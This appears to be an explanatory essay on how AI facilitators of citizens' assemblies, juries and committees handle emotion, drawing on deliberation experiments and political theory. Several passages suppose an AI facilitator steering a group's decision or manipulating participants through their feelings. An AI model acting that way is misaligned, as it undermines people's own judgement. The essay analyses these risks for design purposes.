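# How AI facilitators should respond to emotion in group deliberation without manipulating it

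## Deliberation, facilitators and emotions: the basic terms

Group deliberation is discussion in which people exchange considerations and listen to one another to reach a judgement or decision on a common question. Juries, hiring committees and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. Some of these groups have a facilitator, a person who guides the discussion without taking part in the decision. Since the arrival of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), researchers and companies have begun to give that job to software.

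People in group deliberation get angry or frightened, or go silent. Any response from the facilitator, even carrying on as though nothing had happened, can change what the group decides. Some responses help people think together, while others influence them in ways they would resent if they noticed. This section defines the terms needed to tell the two apart.

### What deliberation is

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. The OECD's definition adds the goal of weighing evidence and looking for common ground. The OECD also distinguishes deliberation from debate, in which people try to win; bargaining, in which they trade concessions;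 dialogue, in which they seek understanding without having to decide anything; and opinion giving, which is usual at town hall meetings and doesn't require people to listen. Anger can arise in any of these, and it becomes part of deliberation when the other participants weigh what it is about.

A citizens' assembly is the most formal example. According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, organizers typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people chosen at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the final group resembles the community in gender, age, geography and social background. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that most assemblies have between 50 and 200 members. The members first agree on rules for working together and on criteria for a good solution. They read evidence and question experts, discuss the options in small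 groups, and draft recommendations over several rounds. Then they vote. Under the procedure in DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a recommendation needs 75 to 80% support to enter the final report.

A hiring committee choosing among three candidates also deliberates, but in an hour and much less formally. Its members know each other, one may be another's boss, and they weren't chosen by lot. Usually there is no facilitator, partly because facilitators are expensive. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up the fees of 316 facilitators in the United States and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

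### What a facilitator does, and four jobs for an AI

Facilitation has no agreed definition. Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, interviewed 22 professionals on six continents for Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google. Some saw themselves as conductors, others as referees, and others as a "container" that holds the group while it works. But they agreed that most of the job is design, done before the meeting. During the meeting, a facilitator keeps time, draws out quiet members, restates what people have said, and often keeps the group from deciding too fast. The facilitator also has to know the "temperature of the room".

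Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, which structure the discussion, for instance by setting an agenda or managing turns, from content interventions, which add a judgement, an interpretation or a recommendation. *The Role of the Facilitator in Deliberative Processes* (newDemocracy, 2020) advises facilitators to focus on process, not the topic, to avoid influencing the group unintentionally.

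A facilitator's comments on emotion are hard to classify as either process or content. "We have ten minutes left" is about process, but "You sound angry about this" interprets the person, if not the topic, and that person may think the interpretation is wrong. In 1993 Phillips and Phillips, whom Alsobay and colleagues quote, held that computers could carry a meeting's messages but could never take over the facilitator's key functions, which included "maintaining awareness of feelings".

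AI systems now do at least four jobs around group discussion:

- An AI facilitator guides the discussion (who speaks, what question comes next, which points it restates) and is not a party to the decision.
- An AI mediator works between parties who are already in dispute, such as a landlord and a tenant, and tries to bring them to a settlement that both accept.
- A content moderator checks individual messages against rules. Enríquez and colleagues want such a system to flag offensive language and suggest other phrasings, without suppressing disagreement.
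- An AI summarizer turns what participants said into a shorter text, for the group or for decision-makers.

Researchers use these names loosely, and one product can do several of the jobs. The Habermas Machine, an LLM system that drafts consensus statements for groups, is part mediator and part summarizer. The distinctions still matter here because each job deals with emotion at a different point. A moderator checks only whether an angry message, taken by itself, breaks a rule. A facilitator has to consider the whole conversation and act on it. A summarizer works later, from a transcript, and either includes the anger in the summary or leaves it out.

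### What AI facilitation achieves so far

Some of the professionals Beacock and Saltz interviewed in early 2025 were already trying out ordinary chatbots for tasks such as summarizing participants' questions during a session or sorting ideas into themes. Letting an LLM run the discussion is a bigger step, and experiments on it have had conflicting results.

The strongest result in its favour comes from a mock hiring exercise. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task, a problem that a group can solve only if its members share what each privately knows. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member had two more that nobody else saw. Each member's ratings favoured a different candidate.

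A third of the groups talked without an LLM. In the rest, an LLM followed the chat and scored three possible moves from 0 to 100 as new messages came in: summarize the discussion, nudge a member who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate against an early consensus. It made the highest-scoring move if the score passed 70, either in front of the whole group or in private messages to individual members. The LLM had no access to the candidates' ratings. Of the 46 groups without the LLM, 15 (32.6%) settled on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the public and private versions.

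The effect is large but imprecisely estimated. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the LLM, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, whether or not they were right. Part of the gain may therefore come from winning over a last holdout rather than from finding the answer. One participant wrote of the facilitator that "it seemed to understand me more than my teammates did". The comment is positive but also slightly worrying, because the facilitator was there to help the teammates understand each other.

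Alsobay and colleagues, whose study first circulated in 2025, found no such improvement. Their 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some got a single written reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM from 2024, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, with every member contributing at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

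Participants rated the LLM above the human facilitators, who were fellow recruits rather than professionals, at drawing out information and summarizing. They also rated it as more distracting, though they found neither very distracting. This was probably because the LLM's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans, and 68% of them called on particular members, compared with 25% of the humans' messages. Some participants liked the prompting. Although nobody had designed the LLM to deal with emotions, it made one participant feel "a bit pressured", as if the system had singled them out.

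Differences between the two systems may explain why only one facilitator improved decisions. They used different models, and only Córdova and colleagues' system argued against early agreement. The tasks may matter as much. In the city experiment, every member's information favoured the same wrong city, so the groups started out agreeing on the wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues' groups started out split, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared wrong favourite would have made the task harder. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which groups divided real money among charities. It found no significant gain in consensus, although participants preferred having the facilitator.

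It seems that an LLM can sometimes improve a decision and sometimes get quiet people to contribute, though members' shares of the talk were about as unequal with Córdova and colleagues' facilitator as without it. These studies provide little evidence of how well an LLM facilitates when people are upset, because an imaginary sporting event and an imaginary faculty post gave participants little reason to get upset, and both hidden-profile tasks had a right answer.

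### What an emotion is

In an invented case with more at stake, a regional health authority wants to close the maternity ward in a small town and has asked twelve residents to deliberate and send a recommendation. An AI facilitator runs the meeting, and afterwards an AI summarizer will write the account that the authority reads. One woman speaks angrily about a night when the ward had no midwife. She had to set out for the distant hospital, and the birth went wrong on the road. One man is afraid for the town's budget because the town pays part of the ward's costs. A third resident says nothing all evening.

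Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, defines emotions as "felt, situational evaluations that motivate action" and identifies twelve roles for them in deliberation. Neblo explains the four parts of the definition with the example of a charging bear. The fear is felt, as the heart races. It is situational because it has an object, the bear. It is an evaluation because it presents the bear as a threat. And it motivates action because it readies a person to fight or run, even if they override the impulse and play dead.

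The woman's anger has the same parts. Her voice shakes, she believes someone has wronged her, and she wants somebody to answer for it. The object of her anger is harder to identify. She may be angry about that night, about the plan to close the ward, or at the officials who drew it up, and these call for different replies. A system that just labels her "upset" leaves out the object, which is the part of her anger the other eleven residents most need to hear about.

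An emotion also differs from a mood in having an object. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* distinguishes them by asking what the state is of or about. Fear of a loose tiger is about the tiger. Grumpiness, which *Emotions* (2017), a handbook chapter, contrasts with anger, has no such target. If half the room is irritable at nine in the evening because the hall is hot, a break is probably the right remedy, but it would not address the concern of people who are upset about a missing midwife.

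Emotional expression is what other people can see and hear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some emotions, such as surprise, have a typical facial expression, and others, such as regret, have none. People also hide or fake emotions. The silent resident may be bored, grieving or afraid of a neighbour across the table, and the silence looks the same in each case.

An emotion is apt when it fits its object in kind and strength, as fear fits a real danger. Neblo distinguishes justified emotions from correct ones. Fear of a bear behind a strong zoo barrier is unjustified, since the person knows about the barrier. Fear of a charging bear that turns out to be friendly is justified but incorrect. The man's fear for the budget could also be justified but incorrect, if the council gave him outdated figures.

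Whether an emotion is apt does not depend on whether it is nice or useful to have. In Neblo's example, someone finds a dangerous bear adorable and so doesn't provoke it by running. The emotion is useful but doesn't fit the bear. An emotion can also fit when there are moral reasons not to feel it, as with amusement at a racist joke that really is funny, an example from a review of *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So telling the woman that her anger is not helping, or that it is making others uncomfortable, doesn't settle whether it is apt.

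Anyone judging whether her anger is excessive would have to decide whether the authority failed her and how dangerous the road is. Those questions are a good part of what the twelve residents have come to settle. A facilitator that treats her anger as excessive has therefore taken a side, even if its tone is neutral.

### Six things a system can do with emotion

In the maternity-ward meeting, the facilitator or the summarizer could do any of the following:

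- Detect it. Affect detection is the automatic inference of emotion from text, voice, face or body. The system might tag the woman's speech as "anger, high".
- Acknowledge it, by stating that she feels something and about what, without endorsing the view that goes with it: "You're angry that there was no midwife that night." This takes no position on whether the ward should stay open.
- Calm it, with an intervention meant to lower the strength of the emotion or of its expression. It might propose a pause, or ask her to put the point more gently. She may then speak more softly and be exactly as angry as before.
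- Invite it. The facilitator could ask the silent resident what the closure would mean for their family, or ask the whole group for testimony, that is, first-person accounts of experiences that bear on the question.
- Display it, by giving its own words or voice the signs of a feeling, as in "I'm so sorry, that is heartbreaking", whether or not there is any feeling behind them.
- Record it. The summary for the health authority can report that a resident described, in anger, a birth that went wrong on the road. It can also report "concerns about travel times".

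Emotional responsiveness is the general term for letting participants' emotions affect what a facilitator or summarizer says or does. A system that detects anger but behaves as it would have anyway is not emotionally responsive. It also matters who sees what the system detects. The professionals in Beacock and Saltz's study liked the idea of having a live overview of a conversation's dynamics themselves, but warned that showing it to participants could bias their reactions or harden existing tensions.

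In practice the six overlap. When a facilitator says, "That sounds terrifying, and I'm so sorry. Shall we all take a breath before we turn to the costs?", it acknowledges a feeling, displays one, tries to calm one and changes the subject. If the residents then recommend closure because of that change of subject, the facilitator has steered them, which means it has caused a shift in what the group decides, whether or not anyone intended it. The woman may go home feeling heard, but whether she got uptake, meaning real consideration of what she said, depends on whether anyone returned to the subject of the road.

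## Whether emotion belongs in deliberation

Whether the residents should discuss the woman's anger about the missing midwife or wait politely for it to pass depends on whether emotion belongs in deliberation. Political theorists have argued about this since the 1980s. Some think a group should decide on reasons alone, while others think such a rule mostly helps people who are good at sounding calm. They disagree partly about what the theory's founders believed. The founders were more open to emotion in their writing than their reputation suggests.

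### The argument for keeping emotion out

Deliberative democracy started as a theory of legitimacy, an attempt to explain what entitles a group to impose a decision on members who dislike it. A majority vote doesn't seem to be enough, because a majority can vote out of prejudice. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that democratic outcomes are legitimate only if they could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Jürgen Habermas held that in good deliberation only the force of the better argument moves anyone. John Rawls asked citizens to defend their positions on fundamental questions with "public reasons", which appeal to political values that citizens share. For example, a believer who wanted to ban Sunday trading would have to give reasons besides scripture.

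None of this mentions feelings. It takes several more steps to reach a ban on them:

1. A decision that binds everyone is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that those people could accept.
2. People can accept a reason only if they can inspect it, which means stating it, questioning it and comparing it with others.
3. Nobody can inspect an emotion in this way. "I'm furious" describes the state of one person, and it gives nobody else anything to agree or disagree with.
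4. Emotion also clouds judgement, so a group in its grip will misjudge even the good reasons it has.
5. Participants should therefore keep emotion out of deliberation, and a facilitator should help them do it.

In *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*, Hickerson and Gastil (2008) give steps 3 and 4 as the usual reasons theorists who follow Habermas distrust emotional appeals. Step 3 is the weak one. If an emotion is an evaluation of a situation, as Neblo defines it, then "I'm furious that there was no midwife" contains a claim others can check and a judgement they can dispute. Step 4 is sometimes true, but it supports keeping emotion out only if the group would judge better without it, and that needs evidence.

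Cohen comes closest to holding the whole argument. In *How Deliberation Feels*, Sharon Krause finds a sharp line between reasons and motives in his texts. Suppose a woman opposes a war because her brother is a soldier and she fears for his life. Her fear explains her position, but for Cohen it isn't yet a reason in public deliberation, because a reason has to consist of "considerations that others have reason to accept". Cohen also thinks that believing you have a reason can change what you want. Someone with no wish to help others may notice that her grounds for not harming them are also grounds for helping them, and may come to want to help. These views concern what can justify a decision and don't require anyone to speak calmly. The sister could turn her fear into a reason by pointing out that other families could lose someone too.

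Rawls's limits on public reason are narrower than critics often suppose. *Don't cut off difference to spite deliberation* (Scudder, 2015) concludes that his text best supports a narrow reading, in which the limits apply only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and only in the formal settings where people decide them. Elsewhere, such as in churches or on talk shows, citizens may argue from whatever they believe. The limits also apply to religious and metaphysical doctrine rather than feeling. Neblo adds that Rawls described justice as fairness as a theory of "our moral sentiments" and thought the sense of justice "continuous with the love of mankind".

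Habermas rejects step 3 outright. In an essay on discourse ethics, he wrote that feelings seem to play the same role in morally justifying actions as sense perceptions play in justifying facts. On this account, a person who feels resentment is relying on a standard that others can also apply. Neblo concedes that the passage comes from Habermas's moral theory, not his theory of law and democracy, but argues that the political theory leaves even more room for emotion.

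Johnson, Black and Knobloch (2016), in *Citizens’ Initiative Review process*, read the founders differently, writing that the early work of Habermas and Cohen treated emotion as something to avoid. Neblo's reading of the texts seems stronger, at least for Habermas. But the critics were also attacking a real habit of mind among people who applied the theory. Krause quotes deliberative theorists who wanted political discussion "unsullied by irrationality" and who refused to call a decision deliberative if passion had driven it.

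### The critics, and what can be said back to them

Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that requiring calm argument favors people who already have standing and shuts out those who make their points in other ways. Sanders proposed testimony as a different standard, under which nobody rules out a participant's view because they voiced it "in an immoderate or emotionally laden way".

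The best reply is that testimony doesn't settle what to do. The woman who lost confidence in the maternity ward and the man who fears for the town's budget can both testify truthfully, and the residents will still need arguments to weigh one account against the other. A defender of Sanders could agree and say that residents weigh the accounts better once they have heard both. A harder problem is that a group can let someone testify and then ignore them. Scudder wants deliberation to secure "inclusive uptake and not just input", and thinks that no rules about speaking can do this unless the listeners are willing to listen.

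Iris Marion Young, whom Hickerson and Gastil quote at length, made a related case in 1996. She argued that theorists who reduce democratic discussion to critical argument build in a cultural bias that "tends to silence or devalue some people or groups". Women, in her account, tend to speak more tentatively than men and to place more value on expressing emotion. She wanted to add three forms of communication to argument. In greeting, people acknowledge one another before they disagree. Rhetoric fits words, tone and imagery to a particular audience. Narrative gives people who haven't lived through something some idea of what it was like.

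The main objection to these forms is that powerful people can use them too. An official can greet a room warmly to disarm it, or tell a moving story about one very unusual patient. Young's defenders can answer that people also mislead each other with statistics, and that the remedy in both cases is to check. That seems right, but some storytellers will find it insulting to have their stories checked. Young's generalizations about gender are also risky, because a facilitator that expected stories from women and arguments from men would bring back the inequality it was trying to remove.

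Cheryl Hall (2007) thinks critics of this kind concede too much. Treating emotional expression as a supplement to deliberation keeps reason and passion separate, and people use that separation to dismiss women and the poor. Hall argues that deliberation already involves passion. In *The Trouble with Passion* (2005), Hall defines passion to include "explicit appreciation of and commitment to something valued". By that definition, the man with the budget figures may be as passionate as the woman with the shaking voice, since he is committed to keeping the town solvent.

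A definition this wide gives a facilitator less guidance. It can cover both steady commitment and shouting, which affect a group differently, and the rationalists were worried about the shouting. Hall's point still suggests a useful practice, which is to ask calm speakers what they care about too, so that the group doesn't treat the woman's concern as a feeling and the man's as a fact.

Krause, who developed the argument of the earlier paper into the book *Civil Passions* (2008), goes further than the others by claiming that impartiality itself depends on emotion. One piece of evidence is that patients with damage to brain regions associated with feeling can often reason well about the costs and benefits of their options but can't settle on one. Krause also challenges an example that another theorist had offered as a triumph of reason. Two men are arguing about whether to use "she" for people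 in general. The one in favour runs out of arguments about fairness and finally says that the other man should do it because he is a gentleman, which the other man finds hard to resist. He could see by logic only that two of his attitudes clashed, and he could have lived with that. He gave way because he cared about being a gentleman and about being consistent.

For Krause, the reasons people share are ultimately things they all care about, such as liberty and equality, and taking up another person's perspective means feeling some of what they feel. Krause would exclude sentiments that violate the principles a democracy rests on, such as the pain a racist feels at anti-discrimination laws. Krause would also exclude sentiments that depend on a factual mistake, such as the hostility someone feels toward immigrants because they wrongly think immigrants are probably terrorists. These tests apply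 with full force only when a decision will bind people. While opinion is still forming, Krause would allow nearly any kind of expression.

A rationalist can reasonably reply that even if nobody can decide anything without caring about something, what causes a decision and what justifies it are separate questions. When Krause dismisses the racist's pain, the justification seems to come from the principle of equal liberty and the facts, which is roughly what Cohen wanted. Krause can answer that the principle has authority only because people are attached to it. Philosophers have disagreed about that since Hume and Kant, but a facilitator can probably do without an answer, because in practice both sides would test the feeling in the same way. A more practical weakness of Krause's account is that it relies on empathy. As Krause acknowledges, powerful people tend to know little about the lives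 of the less powerful, so listeners have the most trouble imagining the feelings that most need a hearing.

### Neblo's answer

Neblo thinks the two camps have been using the word "reason" in different senses. In ordinary speech, its opposite is emotion, as when passion overwhelms someone's reason and they choose badly. For deliberative theorists, its opposite is arbitrary power, as when powerful interests overwhelm a reasoned debate. In an earlier draft of the paper, Neblo listed dogma, structural advantage and ignorance, but not emotion, among the things people exploit against reason.

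This changes what a facilitator should watch for. A head of department can intimidate a hiring committee without showing any emotion, by saying in a level voice that it would be unwise to choose the second candidate. A junior member who says angrily that the committee never read the second candidate's work may be helping the deliberation. Anger can also be a means of intimidation, especially when the boss is the angry one, but on Neblo's view the fault then lies in the boss's hold over the others. That seems right, but it makes the facilitator's job harder, because power is often harder to see in a transcript than anger.

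Neblo bases the positive side of the theory on an analogy that Habermas put to him: "Emotion is to practical reason as sense perception is to scientific reason." Scientists need observations, but any observation can be mistaken, and other people can try to repeat it. A scientist who rejects one owes an explanation. If the analogy holds, the woman's anger is evidence that someone has wronged her. The other residents may conclude that nobody did, but they have to consider the evidence first.

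The analogy between emotions and thermometer readings is imperfect because two people reading the same thermometer normally see the same number, while a landlord and a tenant may feel quite differently about the same eviction. Differences like this make emotional evidence harder to use, but also more important to collect from people in different positions.

Neblo's twelve roles for emotion follow the course of a deliberation, and they fall roughly into four groups.

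Some emotions make deliberation possible. Compassion lets people notice that there is a moral question (role 1). In Neblo's example, city dwellers who see homeless people every day may stop feeling anything and then stop seeing that anyone has a claim on them. Anxiety gives people a motive to deliberate (role 2). Someone who has always voted for one party may start listening to the Greens because they are worried about the climate. Emotion also helps people manage what a group takes for granted (role 6). A member who grows indignant as one man keeps talking over the women has noticed a problem with the discussion that wasn't on the agenda. Empathy lets people see a question from someone else's position (role 7), which most theories of deliberation require.

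Other emotions give the group something to deliberate about. Participants try to express their feelings as explicit claims that the group can examine (role 3), and their reactions to the wording help show whether it is right (role 4). Neblo draws on William James's description of the relief and pleasure of moving from puzzlement to understanding. If a speaker hears her anger restated and doesn't feel that relief, she has a reason to say the restatement is wrong. In some cases, an emotion may count in deliberation without being expressed as a claim (role 5).

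Emotions also matter after the group reaches a conclusion. Unease can be a warning that something went wrong in how the group got there (role 8). Most people have let someone better informed hurry them into agreement, and only later worked out why their unease was justified. If the conclusion stands, a feeling such as shame at breaking a rule preserves it, so people don't have to repeat the reasoning each time (role 9). Emotional sensitivity helps people apply general rules to particular cases (role 10), as when a jury acquits a victim of domestic abuse who has plainly killed her abuser. Emotion also motivates people to act on their decisions (role 11).

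The last role (role 12) applies when deliberation has failed. When a process excludes people, openly or through subtler uses of power, they learn from their indignation that they have a claim, and angry protest can force others to notice it. Neblo's example is ACT UP, an activist group that used direct action during the AIDS epidemic, when policy makers were largely ignoring the crisis.

Neblo describes roles that emotion could play in deliberation, but admits that few studies have tested whether it plays them in real forums. His account still implies that a facilitator that treats unease near the end of a meeting as an obstacle to consensus may be suppressing the group's only warning that it has made a mistake.

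### Should a feeling have to become a reason?

Roles 3 and 5 are in tension. Under one, participants turn an emotion into a statement, such as "the authority knew the ward was short of midwives and did nothing", while under the other, the emotion can count without being restated.

There is a strong case for translating emotion into claims. People who don't share the anger can still use the statement, because they can check whether the authority knew. People who lose the vote are owed something they can argue with. Translation also protects a group from its worst feelings. Krause's tests for excluding bigoted or mistaken sentiments work only if someone has said what the sentiment is about, and "I just don't want those people here" sounds much less respectable once the speaker has to explain why.

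But translating stories into arguments loses some of their meaning. "Concern about travel times" covers the distance to the next hospital but leaves out the sense of betrayal. Whoever does the translating, whether a human chair or an AI system, also gains power over what the group hears. And people can't always say what is bothering them. Neblo quotes William Rehg, a philosopher who writes on Habermas, on emotions that mark "the limit of rational articulation", where a person withholds consent without yet being able to explain why.

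For some emotions, demanding that a person translate them can seem almost offensive. Neblo uses a classic example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. If he stops to work out whether he may prefer her, he has had "one thought too many", because his love is enough. In the draft, Neblo adds that a group may sometimes respect a person's emotion without understanding why they feel it or knowing whether it is correct by some outside standard.

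When people express conflicting emotions without translating them, the group has no way to compare them. If one resident loves the ward where her children were born, another dreads the day the town runs out of money, and neither says more, the more forceful speaker will probably win. Role 5 therefore seems safest where nearly everyone recognizes the emotion and accepts that it should count, but those cases cause the least argument. In contested cases, someone has to translate the emotion, and the person who feels it should be able to reject the translation, which is a fair use of role 4.

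Krause takes a middle position, arguing that a display of feeling can itself be deliberative, without any translation, if it makes a claim about justice or the common good and is meant to change minds about a law or policy. In the early 1990s, ACT UP used mock coffins to express grief and to accuse the public of refusing, out of prejudice, to spend what the epidemic required. The accusation was clear without explanation. This approach works well when the claim is obvious, but twelve residents listening to an angry neighbour may honestly disagree about what she is claiming.

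### What happened in real forums

Johnson and colleagues studied translation in the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of randomly selected voters spends several days examining a ballot measure and then writes a statement of about one page that the state mails to voters with their official pamphlet. The 2010 review, in which 24 panellists met for five days, dealt with longer mandatory sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. It was the most emotionally charged review up to that time.

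The researchers sorted what people said in the transcript into two modes: emotional, which covered intense, evocative language and personal stories, and reasoned, which covered neutral, general language about facts and concepts. Advocates and witnesses on both sides told painful stories and then drew an argument from them. One woman described how a man broke into her home and raped her when she was in seventh grade, and how it affected her family. An advocate described a crash in which his seven-year-old son got a concussion, and complained that the driver spent only two days in jail.

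Almost all the panellists' questions were about facts and law. After the rape survivor's account, one panellist noted that the parole board had cut her attacker's 30-year minimum to 15, and asked whether the board could also halve sentences under the new measure. This question is an example of role 3, because it turned an awful story into something the panel could look up. The moderators encouraged this by telling panellists to think in a "disciplined way" and by reminding them of the statement they had to write. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the structure of the process allowed emotion into the deliberation without letting it dominate.

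The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one moderated panel, with no unmoderated panel for comparison. The coding also can't show what moved the panellists, because someone may ask a calm question about parole out of anger. Most of the emotion came from invited speakers, whose position differs from that of an upset member of the deciding group, like the woman in the maternity-ward meeting. One might also wonder how the rape survivor felt when the panel responded to her story with a question about sentencing. The panel took up her claim, but the researchers found little response to the emotion itself. By 2015 the organizers were asking advocates and witnesses to keep emotional expression to a minimum. Johnson and colleagues thought this was a loss, because such expression can bring out the values behind a policy and draw in people whom technical talk intimidates.

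Experienced facilitators seem to agree that emotion can help deliberation. In a 2006 study by Jane Mansbridge and others, described by Hickerson and Gastil, facilitators watched public discussions and noted what was going well. One marked "increasing passion" as good because it led to a deeper discussion. The facilitators disliked emotion when it made people defensive or kept them from considering other views.

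Hickerson and Gastil tested Sanders's and Young's complaint on 3,312 jurors who served in two Seattle-area courthouses in 2004. If deliberation shuts women out, women should be less satisfied with it, particularly women of lower status. But no demographic characteristic had a significant direct effect on how jurors rated the deliberation, the verdict or their treatment by other jurors. Jury service didn't suppress emotion either, as 83% of women and 74% of men reported feeling some during the trial.

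This is evidence against the strongest version of the critique, but it is weaker than it first appears. About 87% of the jurors were white. The judges thought a question about emotions in the jury room was too sensitive, and only the smaller of the two courthouses allowed it, so the main figures cover emotions during the trial, not during deliberation. Jurors can also feel emotions without voicing them. Most importantly, a juror can be satisfied without having influenced the others, since she may never know that they discounted what she said.

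An experiment on mock juries suggests that this happens. In The Jury Expert's *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors’ Influence* (2016), the psychologist Jessica Salerno and two colleagues describe how students read about a real murder trial and then discussed it by computer with five other jurors. The other jurors' messages were scripted. Four always agreed with the student and one, named JasonS or AliciaS, held out. The holdout made the same arguments in every version, but from the second round on expressed anger, fear or no emotion. After each round the students rated their confidence in their verdict. City AM's *Is it bad to lose your temper at work?* puts the number of students at 210.

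In one experiment, students read typed arguments from a scripted stranger called Jason or Alicia. They became less sure of themselves when Jason got angry, but more sure that Alicia was wrong when she got angry in the same words. Fear made no difference for either. The students took the man's anger as a sign of credibility and the woman's as a sign that she was emotional, and female students did this as much as male ones. *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (2019) reports later experiments in which anger reduced the influence of women but not men, and of Black holdouts but not white ones. A room of neighbours may behave differently from students reading messages from strangers. Still, the arguments were identical, so the gap is hard to attribute to anything but the listeners.

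Saam (2018), in *Recognizing the Emotion Work in Deliberation*, interviewed citizens who had taken part in several real forums and reached a similarly pessimistic view. Disappointment and shame tended to make people leave rather than speak up. People of higher status had more of what Saam calls emotional capital, so these feelings reinforced inequality. Hope, by contrast, strengthened everyone's voice. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue more generally that formally equal procedures don't remove differences of power between participants.

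These findings raise problems for both sides. Sanders and Young wanted to admit emotional speech for the sake of people with less power, but those people seem to be penalized most for using it. A ban wouldn't be neutral either, since it would silence the angry woman to spare her a penalty that her listeners impose. It may be better to change how listeners respond. According to *Closing with Emotion*, a summary of research on anger in court, some evidence suggests that a woman who explains the source of her anger is less likely to be penalized for it. If so, a facilitator could help her by making sure that source is stated clearly, though the experiments above didn't test this.

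### What a facilitator would do for the angry speaker

Few of the theorists would want the facilitator to ask the woman at the maternity-ward meeting to leave her story aside and give her reasons, though the full argument for keeping emotion out would require it. A facilitator following Cohen could let her speak as angrily as she liked, and would then ask what in her experience gives the other residents a reason to keep the ward. She has a good answer, because a ward without a midwife is dangerous for anyone who gives birth there. Rawls's limits probably wouldn't apply to her, since she isn't arguing from a religious doctrine and the residents are only making a recommendation.

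Under Sanders's approach, the facilitator would protect her speaking time, let her finish, and not press her to draw a policy conclusion. It would then offer the same chance to the man worried about the budget and to the resident who has said nothing. Young would have wanted a proper round of greetings earlier, so that the others already knew her as a neighbour before she was angry at them. Hall's account suggests asking the man what he is afraid the town would lose, because otherwise the group may hear his figures as neutral and her story as biased.

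Krause would have the facilitator ask the residents to imagine that night on the road and to imagine being responsible for a town that can't pay its bills. The facilitator would then check the facts behind both feelings, including whether the ward really had no midwife and whether the budget figures are current.

A facilitator following Neblo would first ask who has power over whom. The health authority wrote the proposal and will read the summary, and the woman has no comparable influence. The facilitator might put her anger into words and ask whether it has understood her: "You're saying the authority left the ward without a midwife and nobody has answered for it. Is that right?" If she says no, it should try again or leave her words as they are. Sanders might object even to this, arguing that her testimony needs no editing. The experiments on anger still give some reason to take the risk,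 provided that she has the final say on what she meant and the facilitator treats the man the same way.

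## What makes emotional influence manipulative

A facilitator that puts a resident's anger into words may be helping the group understand her, or it may be using her, for instance to weaken the others' resistance before a vote. It could use the same words in both cases, so the words alone don't show whether it is manipulating anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on the influencer's purpose, the method, or the effect on the person influenced. This matters to designers because some things a facilitator might do count as manipulation on one account but not on another.

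### How manipulation differs from persuasion, coercion and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Giving her reasons hasn't worked, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still charm her, make her feel guilty, heighten a fear she already has about Y, nag her, or sulk until she gives in. The entry lists ten such tactics, most of which work through Tonya's feelings. People could reasonably call any of them manipulation.

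Persuasion, coercion and deception are easier to define than manipulation. Suppose an official from the health authority wants the woman at the maternity-ward meeting to stop opposing the closure. He persuades her if he shows her figures on how much safer births are at the larger hospital and leaves her to judge them. He coerces her if he threatens to close the town's clinic as well unless she keeps quiet. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) takes coercion to mean cutting someone's acceptable choices down to one. The threat leaves her judgement intact, since she gives in because she understands it. He deceives her if he tries to make her believe something he thinks is false, such as that a new ambulance is on order. If he instead tells her with a sigh how much stress she is causing her neighbours, so that she feels too guilty to go on, most people would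 say he is manipulating her.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use true statements. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real crashes that happened recently.

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion makes the category too broad. It would include a candidate who dresses up for a job interview, since a good suit is hardly evidence that someone can do the job. Anyone who also thought manipulation was always wrong would have to conclude that people may influence each other only by argument.

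### Does all emotional influence bypass reason?

Some people would accept something close to that conclusion about feelings. Their argument is short:

1. Emotional influence bypasses reason.
2. Influencing people by bypassing their reason is manipulation.
3. So all emotional influence is manipulation.

Current AI research sometimes comes close to treating emotion itself as manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in LLMs, describes manipulation as often using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past a person's scrutiny. Its example is emotional framing, which can sway judgement through cues unrelated to an argument's merits. The paper doesn't claim that emotional framing always does this, and a designer who assumed so would end up with a facilitator that treats all twelve of Neblo's roles for emotion as threats.

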